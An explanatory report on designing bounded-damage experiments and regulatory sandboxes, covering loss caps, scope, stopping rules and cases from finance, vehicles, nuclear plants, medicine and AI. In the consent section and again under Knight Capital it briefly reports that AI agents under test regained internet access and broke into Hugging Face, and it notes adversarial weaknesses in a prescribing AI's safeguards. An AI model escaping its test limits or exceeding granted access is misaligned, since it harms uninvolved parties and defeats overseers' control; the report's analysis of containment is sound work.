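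If society's payoff is v, the firm's payoff is g(v), where g is increasing and convex (its slope never falls as v rises). This describes a firm that keeps every dollar of the gains but bears only 50 cents of each dollar of harm, or one that has to hurry because its rivals are hurrying. Such a firm is less risk-averse than the regulator, who weighs gains and harms as society does.

As development goes on, the firm learns at least as much as the regulator, but the regulator does not know what the firm will learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each policy by its worst case, which is the lowest expected payoff society could get under any way of learning, and choose the policy with the best worst case.

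The best policy is to let the firm develop freely, with no tax, up to a hard limit. The regulator sets that limit at the level where it would stop if it ran the project itself using only its own evidence, and loosens or tightens the limit as that evidence changes.

No policy can guarantee the regulator more than it would get by running the project itself, because the firm may know nothing the regulator doesn't. A hard limit guarantees at least that payoff whatever the firm learns. If the firm reaches the limit, the result is the same as under the regulator's direct control. If the firm stops earlier, it has seen something discouraging enough to stop even a firm that likes risk, and a more cautious regulator with the same information would have wanted to stop too.

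Taxes do worse because they leave the firm free to continue once it is confident enough. A regulator can set a tax that leads the firm to make the right choice given its initial beliefs. But as development continues without a disaster, the firm grows more confident, and the same tax no longer deters it from continuing.

Koh and Sanguanmoo call the worst version of this "weak optimism". At every stage, either the firm gets conclusive bad news or nothing happens. Each stage without bad news makes the firm just confident enough to continue, though a regulator with the same belief would stop. A harmful technology then goes as far as it can before anyone finds out. Rare, extreme harms tend to produce this pattern, and Koh and Sanguanmoo cite engineered pandemics, market crashes and AI catastrophes as examples.

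A small difference in caution can cause a very large loss. In one example, the regulator's risk aversion is 2 on economists' standard measure, where a higher number means more caution. If the firm's is 1.6, society's worst-case payoff levels off at about −3 on the model's welfare scale as the technology advances, but if it is 1.4, the payoff falls without limit. When the regulator also doesn't know the firm's preferences, only a policy with a hard limit can put a floor under the worst-case payoff, provided that the harm from a very advanced dangerous technology would far exceed the gains from a safe one.

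Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, also finds that a ceiling gives the best worst-case result, in a model of products whose use harms other people. But a uniform tax can be best if the regulator knows whether the people who want the product most do more or less harm with each extra unit.

Rewarding a firm for reaching the limit is a mistake too, because it gives the firm a reason to ignore bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo connect this to a complaint by the legal scholar H. Allen that financial regulators have become "cheerleaders and sponsors" for the firms in their sandboxes. The same problem can arise inside a company. A manager who gets a bonus for completing the payments test has a reason to keep it going after a worrying first day. Someone who is accountable for the company's losses should set the limit, and the team should be free to stop early without a penalty.

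#### What the result depends on

The argument fails if the firm is more cautious than the regulator. The firm's decision to stop early would then be weak evidence that stopping is best for society, and letting it develop freely up to a limit could lead to too little development. A hospital that fears lawsuits, for example, might be more cautious than the regulator when it decides whether to retest patients for penicillin allergies.

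The model also assumes that development is irreversible. A hard limit is less useful if a regulator can easily undo a step that went too far. Someone must also be able to measure the level and stop the firm at the limit, which is easier with a bank balance than with an AI system's abilities.

The guarantee covers only society's *expected* payoff under the worst way of learning, so a disaster at the level the regulator picks could still cause far more loss than anyone agreed to risk. A bounded-damage experiment must limit both how far the test goes and how much could be lost at that level.

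Koh and Sanguanmoo don't think planning for the worst case is usually a good guide to policy. They defend it here by arguing that it has little downside when the regulator learns quickly, as in a drug trial, and prevents very large losses when the regulator learns slowly. They also accept that regulators can set limits too tight, and their theorems are more about the form of the limit than its size.

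Some side effects appear only after months, however many people use a product. In a later paper, *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) therefore let the firm and the regulator learn both by expanding the technology and by waiting. The best policy in this model is a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period, again adjusted to the regulator's evidence. Among the policies with the best guarantee, it is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway, at least when there are finitely many levels to choose from. They leave open where the limits should be, who should decide, and how to enforce them.

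On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with developers having to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going further. It had paused training of its most capable models in September and cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, this pressure from rivals makes a firm less cautious.

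Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). OpenAI's proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments would play (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). Dario Amodei, who heads its rival Anthropic, wants Congress to write rules into law and give a regulator the power to block dangerous models (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Amodei's answer fits the economic argument better, because a competing company is poorly placed to set a limit for everyone else.

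### Who pays if it goes wrong

The people who run a test usually gain from it, but some of the harm may fall on people who gain nothing. The usual remedies are to get those people's consent and to compensate them.

When Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) planned the first regulatory sandbox for financial firms, it considered four ways to protect customers. In FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), these are:

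- testing only on customers who have given informed consent, after learning of the risks and the available compensation;
- agreeing disclosure, protection and compensation separately for each test;
- giving customers the same rights as any other firm's customers, including access to the national ombudsman and compensation scheme;
- making the firm compensate all losses, including investment losses, and prove beforehand that it has the capital to do so.

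The FCA preferred to decide case by case, using the other approaches where they suited the test. The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* adds that ordinary consumers should not bear the risks of testing, so they always keep their right to complain and their access to the compensation scheme. Only sophisticated customers may agree to limit their claims, and only where the law allows it. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*, the safeguards in the first two groups of tests included extra capital requirements.

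Lifting a rule can also remove someone's right to compensation. Where the FCA has waived one of its own rules for a test, the compensation scheme covers a customer only if the firm broke the general law, for example through negligence. Anyone relaxing a restriction therefore needs to check which claims depended on it. A letter in which the regulator promises not to punish the firm is less risky for customers, because the firm remains liable to them.

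Making a firm repay all the harm it causes helps the victims and also brings the firm's interests closer to society's, because the firm no longer benefits from ignoring the harm. This incentive only covers harm the firm can afford to repay. If a firm with $300,000 causes $1 million of harm, at least $700,000 goes uncompensated, and the firm had no financial reason to consider that part when it planned the test.

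A bond can help with this because victims don't have to rely on the firm staying solvent. The tester deposits money with a third party, who pays anyone the test harms and returns the rest afterwards. The deposit can equal the tolerance. Insurance lets a small firm cover a larger loss than it could deposit, and an insurer may insist on safeguards before it agrees. But policies also have limits, and a firm whose premium doesn't depend on its conduct has less reason to be careful once insured. None of these arrangements reduces the harm itself, and money can't compensate for a death.

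In the payments test, if a thief takes a supplier's payment, the firm still owes the supplier and must pay again, so it bears the main loss. But the delay could also harm the supplier. If a small business misses its payroll because $500 arrived a month late, the $100,000 cap does not include that loss. The firm could promise to replace any missing payment within a day, using money set aside outside the test account.

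Consent works only for people the tester can identify and ask. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. The agents carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which stresses that OpenAI's employees had decided how to test and supervise the models.

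A tester isn't entitled to decide how much harm other people should accept, even if the restriction itself harms them, as a mistaken penicillin allergy label harms patients. If outsiders could suffer a serious loss, someone who represents them should have to approve the maximum loss allowed, and the tester should show in advance that it can compensate them.

### One budget for all the tests

A loss cap that is sensible for one test can be too high when many teams adopt it. If 50 teams each run a test with a $100,000 cap, the company could lose $5 million without any team exceeding its cap. If the teams use the same AI agent, a single fault could cause all 50 losses in the same week.

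The company therefore needs one total budget, controlled by someone who can see every test. A workable rule is that the losses so far this year, plus the tolerances of all the tests now running, must never exceed the total. With a budget of $1 million, the company can start ten of these tests at once. If one loses its full $100,000 and the others lose nothing, the company can run nine in the next round. The rule keeps the year's losses within $1 million even if every later test fails completely, as long as the individual caps hold. A company whose tests could also injure people or expose private data needs separate limits for those harms.

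With a budget, the company must also compare proposals, and it will often find that it needs fewer tests. Information is useful every time someone faces the same decision, so Fenwick and colleagues multiply its value by the number of people who stand to benefit. In their example, perfect information about three treatments adds the equivalent of two years of healthy life per patient. With 100 patients a year for five years, and each healthy year valued at $50,000, that information is worth about $47 million.

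If all 50 teams faced the same decision about the same agent, a perfect test would be worth 50 × $180,000, or $9 million, and one team could run it with $100,000 at risk. Repeating the test in the other 49 teams would put up to $4.9 million more at risk, and the company would learn nothing new. In practice the teams' suppliers and invoices differ, so a few more tests may be worthwhile, but each should address a question that the earlier results left open.

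A company's loss budget covers only its own tests. If 100 companies each budget for a loss of up to $1 million and use the same agent, up to $100 million is at risk, and no single company can see the total. A regulator that approves each test could add up the budgets and refuse further tests if the total is too high, but only if companies have to report their budgets.

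## Defining the scope of the test

A tolerance of $100,000 does not tell anyone which payments the agent may make. The people running the test still have to choose a scope, and one formula links it to the tolerance:

greatest loss = units exposed × greatest loss per unit + spillover

A unit is whatever the harm falls on, such as a payment, a patient or a vehicle. Spillover is harm that reaches people or systems outside the scope. Rearranging the formula gives the largest number of units a test can include:

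units exposed ≤ (tolerance − spillover) ÷ greatest loss per unit

In the payments test, the firm can lose at most $500 per payment. With no spillover, it can allow $100,000 ÷ $500 = 200 payments. If it might also owe suppliers up to $20,000 for the consequences of late payment, it has $80,000 left for the payments themselves, so it can allow 160.

Very different tests can fit within the same tolerance. The last column of the table gives the highest failure rate that would still be plausible (at 95 percent confidence) if no payment went wrong and failures were independent.

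| Payments | Most per payment | Greatest loss | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $5,000 | $100,000 | 14% |
| 200 | $500 | $100,000 | 1.5% |
| 2,000 | $50 | $100,000 | 0.15% |

A thief who would forge a $5,000 invoice may not bother with one for $50, so a test of two thousand small payments could miss the fraud that the approval step exists to stop. The firm should first set the payment amount high enough to include the kind of invoice it wants to know about, and then work out how many payments it can afford.

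When the greatest loss per unit is a life, the formula gives a figure nobody would accept. If an AI system prescribes for 250 patients, the worst conceivable outcome is 250 deaths. Tests in medicine therefore rarely have a hard cap. Their designers reduce the harm a mistake could do to each patient and rely on evidence that serious harm is unlikely.

Utah gives AI companies temporary relief from state rules to learn whether the rules need changing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes one such pilot, in which Nolla Health's software diagnoses and treats mild acne. The software may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. It may not order isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, and it must turn away anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or refer them to a doctor. These limits on which drugs and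 patients are included protect people more than a limit on the number of patients would.

### Limits by construction and limits by instruction

The scope of a test can limit the number of units, the amount at stake in each, the place, the people, the permitted actions and the access the test requires. Each limit can be set by construction, which makes it impossible to break, or by instruction, which works only if someone obeys it.

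| Limit on | In the payments test | By construction | By instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 20 payments a day | The bank rejects the 21st | The agent's prompt tells it to stop at 20 |
| Amount | $500 each, $100,000 in all | The bank rejects larger payments and allows no overdraft | A policy document states the maximum |
| Place | Domestic payments from one account | The bank blocks transfers abroad | The team agrees to leave out foreign suppliers |
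| People | Existing suppliers | The bank pays only accounts on a fixed list | The prompt tells the agent to ignore new suppliers |
| Actions | Paying invoices | The agent's login cannot edit supplier records | The prompt forbids edits |
| Access | One login | The login expires after day 10 | Someone has to remember to cancel it |

Instructions are worth giving because they make a loss less likely, but the firm should count only limits built into the test setup when it calculates the worst-case loss. Suppose the test account could draw on the firm's main account, which holds $3 million, and the only safeguard was an instruction in the prompt not to do so. The agent would probably comply, and the expected loss might barely change, but the worst-case loss would rise from $100,000 to $3 million.

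Many real limits combine the two forms. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, has agreed that the system will not handle controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them. That agreement is an instruction to the company, but the software also contains "hard stops" against unauthorized dispensing of these drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers still found possible weaknesses when someone deliberately tries to trick the system. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely, but this does not settle how bad the worst case could be.

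A legal maximum depends on compliance, since a law that allows a carmaker to build 2,500 vehicles does not physically stop the production line at that number. Such a limit works well enough for cars because they take a long time to build, inspectors can count them, and the carmaker has a lot to lose by breaking the law. A software agent, however, can exceed a limit thousands of times before anyone reads the log.

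### What the $100,000 does not cover

The test account's balance caps the money paid out. Spillover needs separate limits, and in the payments test it could come from at least four places.

The first is the suppliers' bank details. The agent can pay at most 200 invoices, but if its login gives it access to the whole supplier file, it could leak every supplier's details. Limiting payments doesn't reduce this risk, because the risk depends on what the agent can read. The firm can instead give the agent reference numbers, as suggested earlier, so that it can't read the details.

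Late payment could also cost a small supplier far more than $500. Besides promising to replace missing payments quickly, the firm could exclude suppliers that depend on it for most of their income from the test. It would then learn nothing about how the agent handles their invoices, so it might want to keep human approval for them after the test.

Changes to shared records could do more damage. If the agent can edit the supplier file, it might replace a correct account number with a thief's. Most of the firm's payments stay outside the test, where staff approve them by comparing each one with the supplier file. Staff would see nothing wrong with a payment that matched the altered record, so a fault inside the test could misdirect payments that people had checked. The agent needs permission to read the file, but not to change it.

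Finally, access can continue after the test ends. On day 11 the account may be empty, but a login, a software key or a scheduled payment may still work. The risk is greatest when somebody lends the agent an administrator's login to save time, because that login may also give access to the main account. The firm should create a login only for this test, set it to expire automatically, and block scheduled payments.

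All these remedies remove the agent's access to something. Estimating the spillover and subtracting it from the tolerance works for compensation that the firm can cap by contract, but nobody can set a reliable upper limit on the cost of a leaked supplier file.

### Vehicles that do not meet safety standards

New vehicles in the United States must meet federal safety standards, many of which assume a human driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can exempt a manufacturer from particular standards under its Part 555 programme. NHTSA's examples of vehicles an exemption could cover are those without steering wheels, driver-operated brakes or rearview mirrors.

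NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* lists four grounds on which a manufacturer can apply for an exemption. The first three are developing a new safety feature, developing a low-emission vehicle, and selling or operating a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as one that complies. Exemptions on these grounds cover up to 2,500 vehicles a year for up to two years. The fourth ground is financial hardship, which only small manufacturers can claim, and that exemption lasts up to three years. The applicant must name each standard it wants to be exempt from, and the others still apply.

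The annual cap of 2,500 was still in place in June 2026, as Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the cap in steps to 100,000, but the bill never became law.

The two-year limit applies to production, so vehicles can stay on the road long after it ends. A manufacturer could build 5,000 vehicles in two years, and if each ran for ten years, the public would face 50,000 vehicle-years of exposure. The exemption's conditions apply to each vehicle for its whole life, and NHTSA can change or end an exemption that no longer serves the public interest.

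Limiting the number of vehicles also does not cap the number of deaths, because one vehicle can kill its passengers and people in the street. It limits how many vehicles could share a fault. NHTSA addresses the chance of a fault by requiring evidence about safety. Under the fourth of its listed grounds, this means showing that the vehicle is as safe overall as a compliant one. The Part 555 exemption is therefore only partly a bounded-damage experiment.

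NHTSA also plans to attach operating authorizations to some exemptions. These would set where and how the vehicles may run, while the law fixes their number. The agency could widen the authorizations as the technology develops.

On 30 July 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption for a passenger vehicle without manual controls. It was the first Part 555 exemption of its kind, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. The next day, NHTSA published an interim rule that allows exemptions to cover vehicles built before the exemption takes effect. A manufacturer that has already built a test fleet may therefore be able to put it into commercial service.

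### Test exceptions in nuclear plants

Because a nuclear reactor is a single unit, its operators have to make a test safer by reducing what could go wrong in it, rather than by exposing fewer units to the test.

Each American nuclear plant operates under technical specifications, which limit variables such as power, coolant temperature and the position of the control rods that slow the chain reaction. After refuelling, operators need to measure how the new core behaves, and some measurements require rod positions that the specifications normally forbid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, NUREG-1431, allow an exception for these "physics tests".

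During the tests, operators may suspend several named limits, including some on the alignment and insertion of the control rods, but every other specification stays in force. In return, they must keep the reactor at or below 5 percent of full power, keep the coolant above a minimum temperature, and preserve a required margin for shutting the reactor down. If power exceeds 5 percent, they must immediately open the breakers that keep the rods raised, which drops the rods into the core and stops the reaction.

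The exception pairs each relaxation with a tighter limit somewhere else. It keeps the reactor below full power during the test, although a reactor in normal operation can run at full power. Similarly, the firm in the payments test drops human approval but adds a $500 ceiling that its other payments do not have.

### Sandboxes for AI

Regulators who set up AI sandboxes usually fix the duration and leave the number of exposed people to a separate plan, as in the European Union's AI Act, which sets safety requirements for AI products. Article 57 of the Act requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the sandboxes to be running by 2 August 2027 and allows the EU's AI Office to open one too.

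In an EU sandbox, a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. The Act sets no maximum duration. Under Article 58, the period should suit the project's complexity and scale, and the authority may extend it. Article 59 lets certain public-interest projects reuse personal data collected for another purpose. A company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for any damage it causes.

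Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers tests in real conditions outside a regulatory sandbox and sets stricter time limits than apply inside one. A test may last up to six months, and the company may extend it once by up to six more. The test plan must describe the places, people and period involved, and the authority has to approve it. The company normally needs the participants' informed consent, and someone must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This last condition rules out some irreversible harms, but the Act sets no maximum number of participants.

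The European Union's amendments kept these time limits but widened the range of products that companies may test. Article 60 used to cover only systems for sensitive uses such as hiring and education, and now also covers AI in products such as toys and lifts. A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of AI in products such as cars and aircraft, under national rules that they must first report to the European Commission. The new testing provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

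The main requirements that these tests would relax have not yet taken effect. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) explains, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a company has less to gain from a sandbox. *Testbed Europe* also warns that a company cannot escape the Act by calling a product a "beta", because the Act can apply even to free products.

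The EU is also trying to make sandboxes in other fields more consistent. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, discusses a recommendation on common principles that the European Commission proposed to the Council on 9 September 2026. Divissenko sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Because the recommendation would not be binding, it could encourage regulators to cap exposure but not require it.

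Vietnam sets the limits of a test in each company's certificate. Under Decree 142/2026, which took effect on 1 May 2026, the certificate must state the test's scope, geographical area, duration and scale, as Viet Nam News reports. It must also list the legal requirements the authority has eased and the circumstances in which the authority may suspend the test. The certificate gives no right to deploy the system afterwards.

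When a certificate states a maximum scale, that is the number of units to use in the formula, but the authorities choose it case by case. Vietnamese law also allows exemptions from civil, criminal and administrative liability during a test if the company keeps to its conditions. If a company uses such an exemption, the people it harms may have no one to claim compensation from.

According to *Pioneering AI health innovations regulatory sandbox launched*, the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, will admit up to 10 manufacturers to the first phase of its new sandbox for medical AI and supervise them as they deploy their devices in working clinics. This cap helps the regulator manage its workload, but ten manufacturers could treat a hundred patients or a hundred thousand, so limiting harm requires a cap on the number of people who could be harmed.

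### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has published the full terms of its agreement with Doctronic, so outsiders can see exactly what the state relaxed. Doctronic's AI asks patients about their health and current medicines, and decides whether to renew a prescription a clinician has already written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, suspends state enforcement against the company for letting the AI authorize renewals. It also protects a clinician who relies on the AI and lets their name be used on the renewal. Federal law, privacy law and other state law still apply, and patients keep their right to sue.

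The agreement allows the AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start or change a treatment. The AI may renew only drugs on a fixed list, which had 192 entries according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. The first term ran for 12 months, to October 2026, and the state may grant up to two extensions.

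Physicians check the AI's decisions in three phases. For the first 250 patients, they review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000, they review every renewal afterwards. From then on, they check a sample of 5 to 10 percent each month. The agreement sets no maximum number of patients, so exposure has no fixed limit once the third phase begins.

The first phase barely relaxes the restriction, because a physician still approves every prescription, but it shows what the AI would have done without that approval. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the AI recommended and wanted more information about the other 9 percent. At that rate, 1,000 renewals in the second phase would include about 90 that a physician would have held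 back. Many of those would probably do no harm, but the patient could have the drug before anyone reviewed the prescription.

The state has since narrowed the scope by removing butalbital, a barbiturate, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. It also changed the rule for leaving the first phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The original threshold was 250 prescriptions in total, and now each group of medicines must reach 250 separately. Drugs that can do different kinds of harm need separate limits, because under the old rule the AI could have qualified on blood-pressure tablets and then renewed blood thinners that physicians had hardly seen it handle.

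Doctors have objected to how the state set the scope. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained on 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That review is a good reason to continue the first phase, but it does not address the board's worries about the later ones. The board has since formed a working group that comments on new proposals.

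A scope can also widen after it has been approved. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes major changes to an AI tool that would have faced closer scrutiny if proposed at the start. Utah's agreement lets the director of the AI office amend Doctronic's proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division. This flexibility helps when the state wants to remove a risky drug. An agreement could let one official narrow the scope but require a new review to widen it.

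The table compares the schemes by what they relax, what they cap and what they leave in place.

| Scheme | What it lifts | What it caps | What stays in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle exemption | Named safety standards | 2,500 vehicles a year on most grounds; two or three years of production | Other standards; the exemption's conditions, for the vehicle's life |
| Nuclear physics tests | Named limits, mainly on control rods | Power, at 5 percent | All other specifications |
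| EU sandbox | Fines under the AI Act | Whatever the plan states | Liability for damage |
| EU real-world test | Some requirements that apply before a product's release | Six months, plus six | Liability; normally consent |
| Vietnamese sandbox | Requirements named in the certificate | Area, duration and scale, case by case | The certificate's safety conditions |
| Utah prescription pilot | State enforcement over AI renewals | Drugs, actions and time | Other laws; patients' right to sue |

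Only the vehicle exemption has a legal limit on the number of units, and none of the schemes states a maximum total loss. A company that wants to run a true bounded-damage experiment in a sandbox will usually have to add its own cap.

### The dispute over the SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025 to create a federal programme of this kind. The bill would grant AI developers two-year waivers from federal regulations and allow four renewals, for a total of up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Applicants would have to explain which rules obstruct their product and how they would reduce the risks of waiving them.

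Cruz argues that many federal rules predate AI and hold back American companies competing with China. On this view, a waiver lets a developer show that a rule is unnecessary, and Congress can then use that evidence to change the rule. Cruz also says a waiver is not a free pass, because developers would still have to obey every law it did not cover.

The first part of this case is strong, since it is hard to find out whether a rule is needed if nobody may relax it. The second part is weaker. The remaining laws may not address the harm the waived rule was meant to prevent, and a lawsuit after an injury does not limit how many people a product injures.

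In *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (September 2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the bill an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The formula supports this charge if the waivers come without firm caps on users or losses. A product could grow from 1,000 users to 100 million by the tenth year, none of them protected by the waived rule. By then people and businesses might depend on it, and regulators would find it hard to restore the rule even if the evidence favoured doing so.

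Ten years is far longer than Utah's 12 months or the EU's six, but the potential harm also depends on how many people are exposed. A ten-year waiver for at most 500 volunteers could do less harm than a six-month waiver for a product that everyone uses. Congress could meet much of the objection by requiring each waiver to state a maximum number of people and a maximum loss per person, with money set aside to cover those losses. Regulators could then raise the maximum as evidence came in, which is close to the best policy in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model. Developers could still run their test, but they could not grow without limit during it.

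## Limiting how long the test runs and when it stops

The restriction should return automatically on the test's end date unless someone decides to keep it lifted. An end date does not cap the loss, because a fast failure can do all its damage on the first day.

### Why the restriction should return by default

People forget about tests, change jobs and put off reviews. If a restriction stays lifted until somebody restores it, this neglect leaves people exposed without anyone having decided to do so. A test that expires unless somebody renews it loses only some time and data when it is neglected. Expiry also means that the people who want to continue have to make the case for it.

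The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) applied the same idea to a restriction when it limited how firms could sell ordinary customers contracts for difference, which are bets on a price made largely with borrowed money. According to the Central Bank of Ireland, the measure first applied for three months from 1 August 2018. ESMA had to renew it to keep it in force, and the Central Bank's *ESMA to renew restrictions on CFDs for a further three months* shows that it did so again from 1 February 2019.

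Renewal can become a formality. If the firm in the payments test refills the account at each renewal, four of them raise the total at risk from $100,000 to $500,000. Whoever set the first tolerance should therefore approve each renewal as if it were a new test.

Test data can outlast a test, just as a working login can. In October 2011 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, ran a weekend disaster drill with made-up data. On Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC.

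### How much is lost before the stop

A stopping rule is a condition, written down beforehand, that ends the test early. How much it saves depends on how fast the harm accumulates and how long people take to notice and react:

loss before a stop = loss rate × (detection lag + time to stop) + any single jump

The detection lag is the time between the start of a harm and its discovery. A jump is a loss that happens all at once, so no one can interrupt it.

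The agent in the payments test can spend $10,000 a day. Suppose it starts paying a thief on Monday morning and a supplier reports the missing money on Wednesday. If the agent makes all of Wednesday's payments before anyone restores human approval, it will have made 60 bad payments over three days, for a loss of $30,000. If nobody notices, the stopping rule is never triggered and only the account balance limits the loss, to $100,000.

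The firm can reduce the $30,000 by slowing the agent down. At four payments a day, three bad days would cost $6,000, but the 200 payments would take 50 working days. It could instead phone suppliers on the day of each payment, which would shorten the lag and keep the test at 10 days.

In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) find a similar relationship for programs that learn by trial and error which actions are unsafe. If damage can take up to L steps to appear, their upper limit on the expected number of unsafe actions is proportional to L + 1, so a lag of two steps triples the limit compared with no lag. They say the limit is loose, so the actual number may be much lower.

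#### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange began a 12-month pilot programme for small investors' orders, with an exemption from a federal trading rule. That day Knight Capital lost more than $460 million, over $10 million for every minute that its software kept trading. The exemption did not cause the loss, but the pilot's end date did nothing to limit it.

Knight had written new software for the programme and installed it over several days on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that turned it on. The old function relied on a counter to stop it when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, which no longer stopped. In 45 minutes it made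 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

Knight could have found the fault before trading opened. From 8:01 its systems sent staff 97 emails identifying the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw an unusual position building. From then on, the main problem was how long Knight took to stop the trading.

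Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair it while it traded. At one point they reverted the seven servers where the new software worked correctly to the earlier version, which activated the old function on those servers too.

The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a position limit of $2 million, but reaching it did not block further orders, and the monitoring screen did not display the limit. Knight's positions grew to about $6.65 billion, at an average of $2.5 million a second. No person could have enforced the limit at that speed, but an automatic block on new orders might have. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face took about six actions a minute, which was also too fast for a person to check each step.

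### When the loss jumps past the stop

Even an automatic stop fails if the loss arrives in a single jump. From September 2011, the Swiss National Bank kept the euro from falling below 1.20 Swiss francs. On 15 January 2015, it abandoned this floor with immediate effect (Jordan, 2015, *The rationale for discontinuing the minimum exchange rate and lowering interest rates*).

In *Gauging market dynamics using trade repository data*, Cielinska, Joseph and colleagues (2017) used trading records to reconstruct what followed. The euro fell below 1.20 francs after 47 seconds. The franc had risen 11 percent against the euro within two minutes and 41 percent within 20 minutes, and it ended the day 14 percent higher. Many people wanted to buy francs in those first 20 minutes, but only three dealers appeared to be supplying customers in the market for future delivery.

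A client of a Swiss bank had bought 2 million euros at about 1.204 francs each and placed a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell if the price fell to 1.194. Selling at that price would have lost about 20,000 francs. The bank suspended trading for almost an hour and then sold at around 1.04, losing the client roughly 328,000 francs. The client's account was left 287,641.95 francs overdrawn, according to CDBF's *The end of the minimum exchange rate and the unexecuted stop-loss order*.

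The Swiss Federal Court made the client pay. It distinguished between triggering a stop order, which happens at the earliest when the price crosses the threshold, and executing it, which happens later. The last tradable price before the market became illiquid was still above 1.194, so the bank could not have sold at the client's price. CDBF's *Electronic forex trading with leverage* describes a similar case in which the court also sided with the bank, which had halted trading for 54 minutes and then filled stop orders at the best price available.

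A faster reaction would not have helped either client. A client who bought euros without borrowing could have lost no more than the purchase price, just as the payments test can lose no more than the account holds. ESMA's 2018 measure capped losses differently, by guaranteeing that ordinary customers could not lose more than the money in their accounts. The firm that sold the contract bears the rest of the loss.

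### Waiting after the first dose

In a drug trial, the loss rate is the number of people dosed per hour. On 13 March 2006, researchers in London began the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system, giving six healthy men the drug and two a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*, report that the infusions started at 8:00 and followed at 10-minute intervals. Five of the six men who received the drug developed severe headaches, after a median of 60 minutes and a minimum of 50.

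The sixth man received the drug at 9:00, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). The researchers were therefore dosing about six people an hour when harm took about an hour to detect, and the drug harmed all six. Within 16 hours they were all critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They all survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

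If the researchers had dosed one man and waited a day, the other five would have been spared. Two hours would probably have been enough, since every recipient had back pain within 95 minutes. Spacing the doses limits how many people a drug harms but not how badly it harms each one, so it would not have helped the first man.

Nobody seems to have chosen the interval between doses for safety. According to the volunteers' information sheet, staff would stagger the doses "for practical reasons", and neither the medicines regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee questioned the timing. The Royal Statistical Society recommends that every protocol justify a "proper interval", long enough for problems to emerge before the next person receives the drug. The Society found no compelling reason to treat people together except speed, cost, convenience and less variable data.

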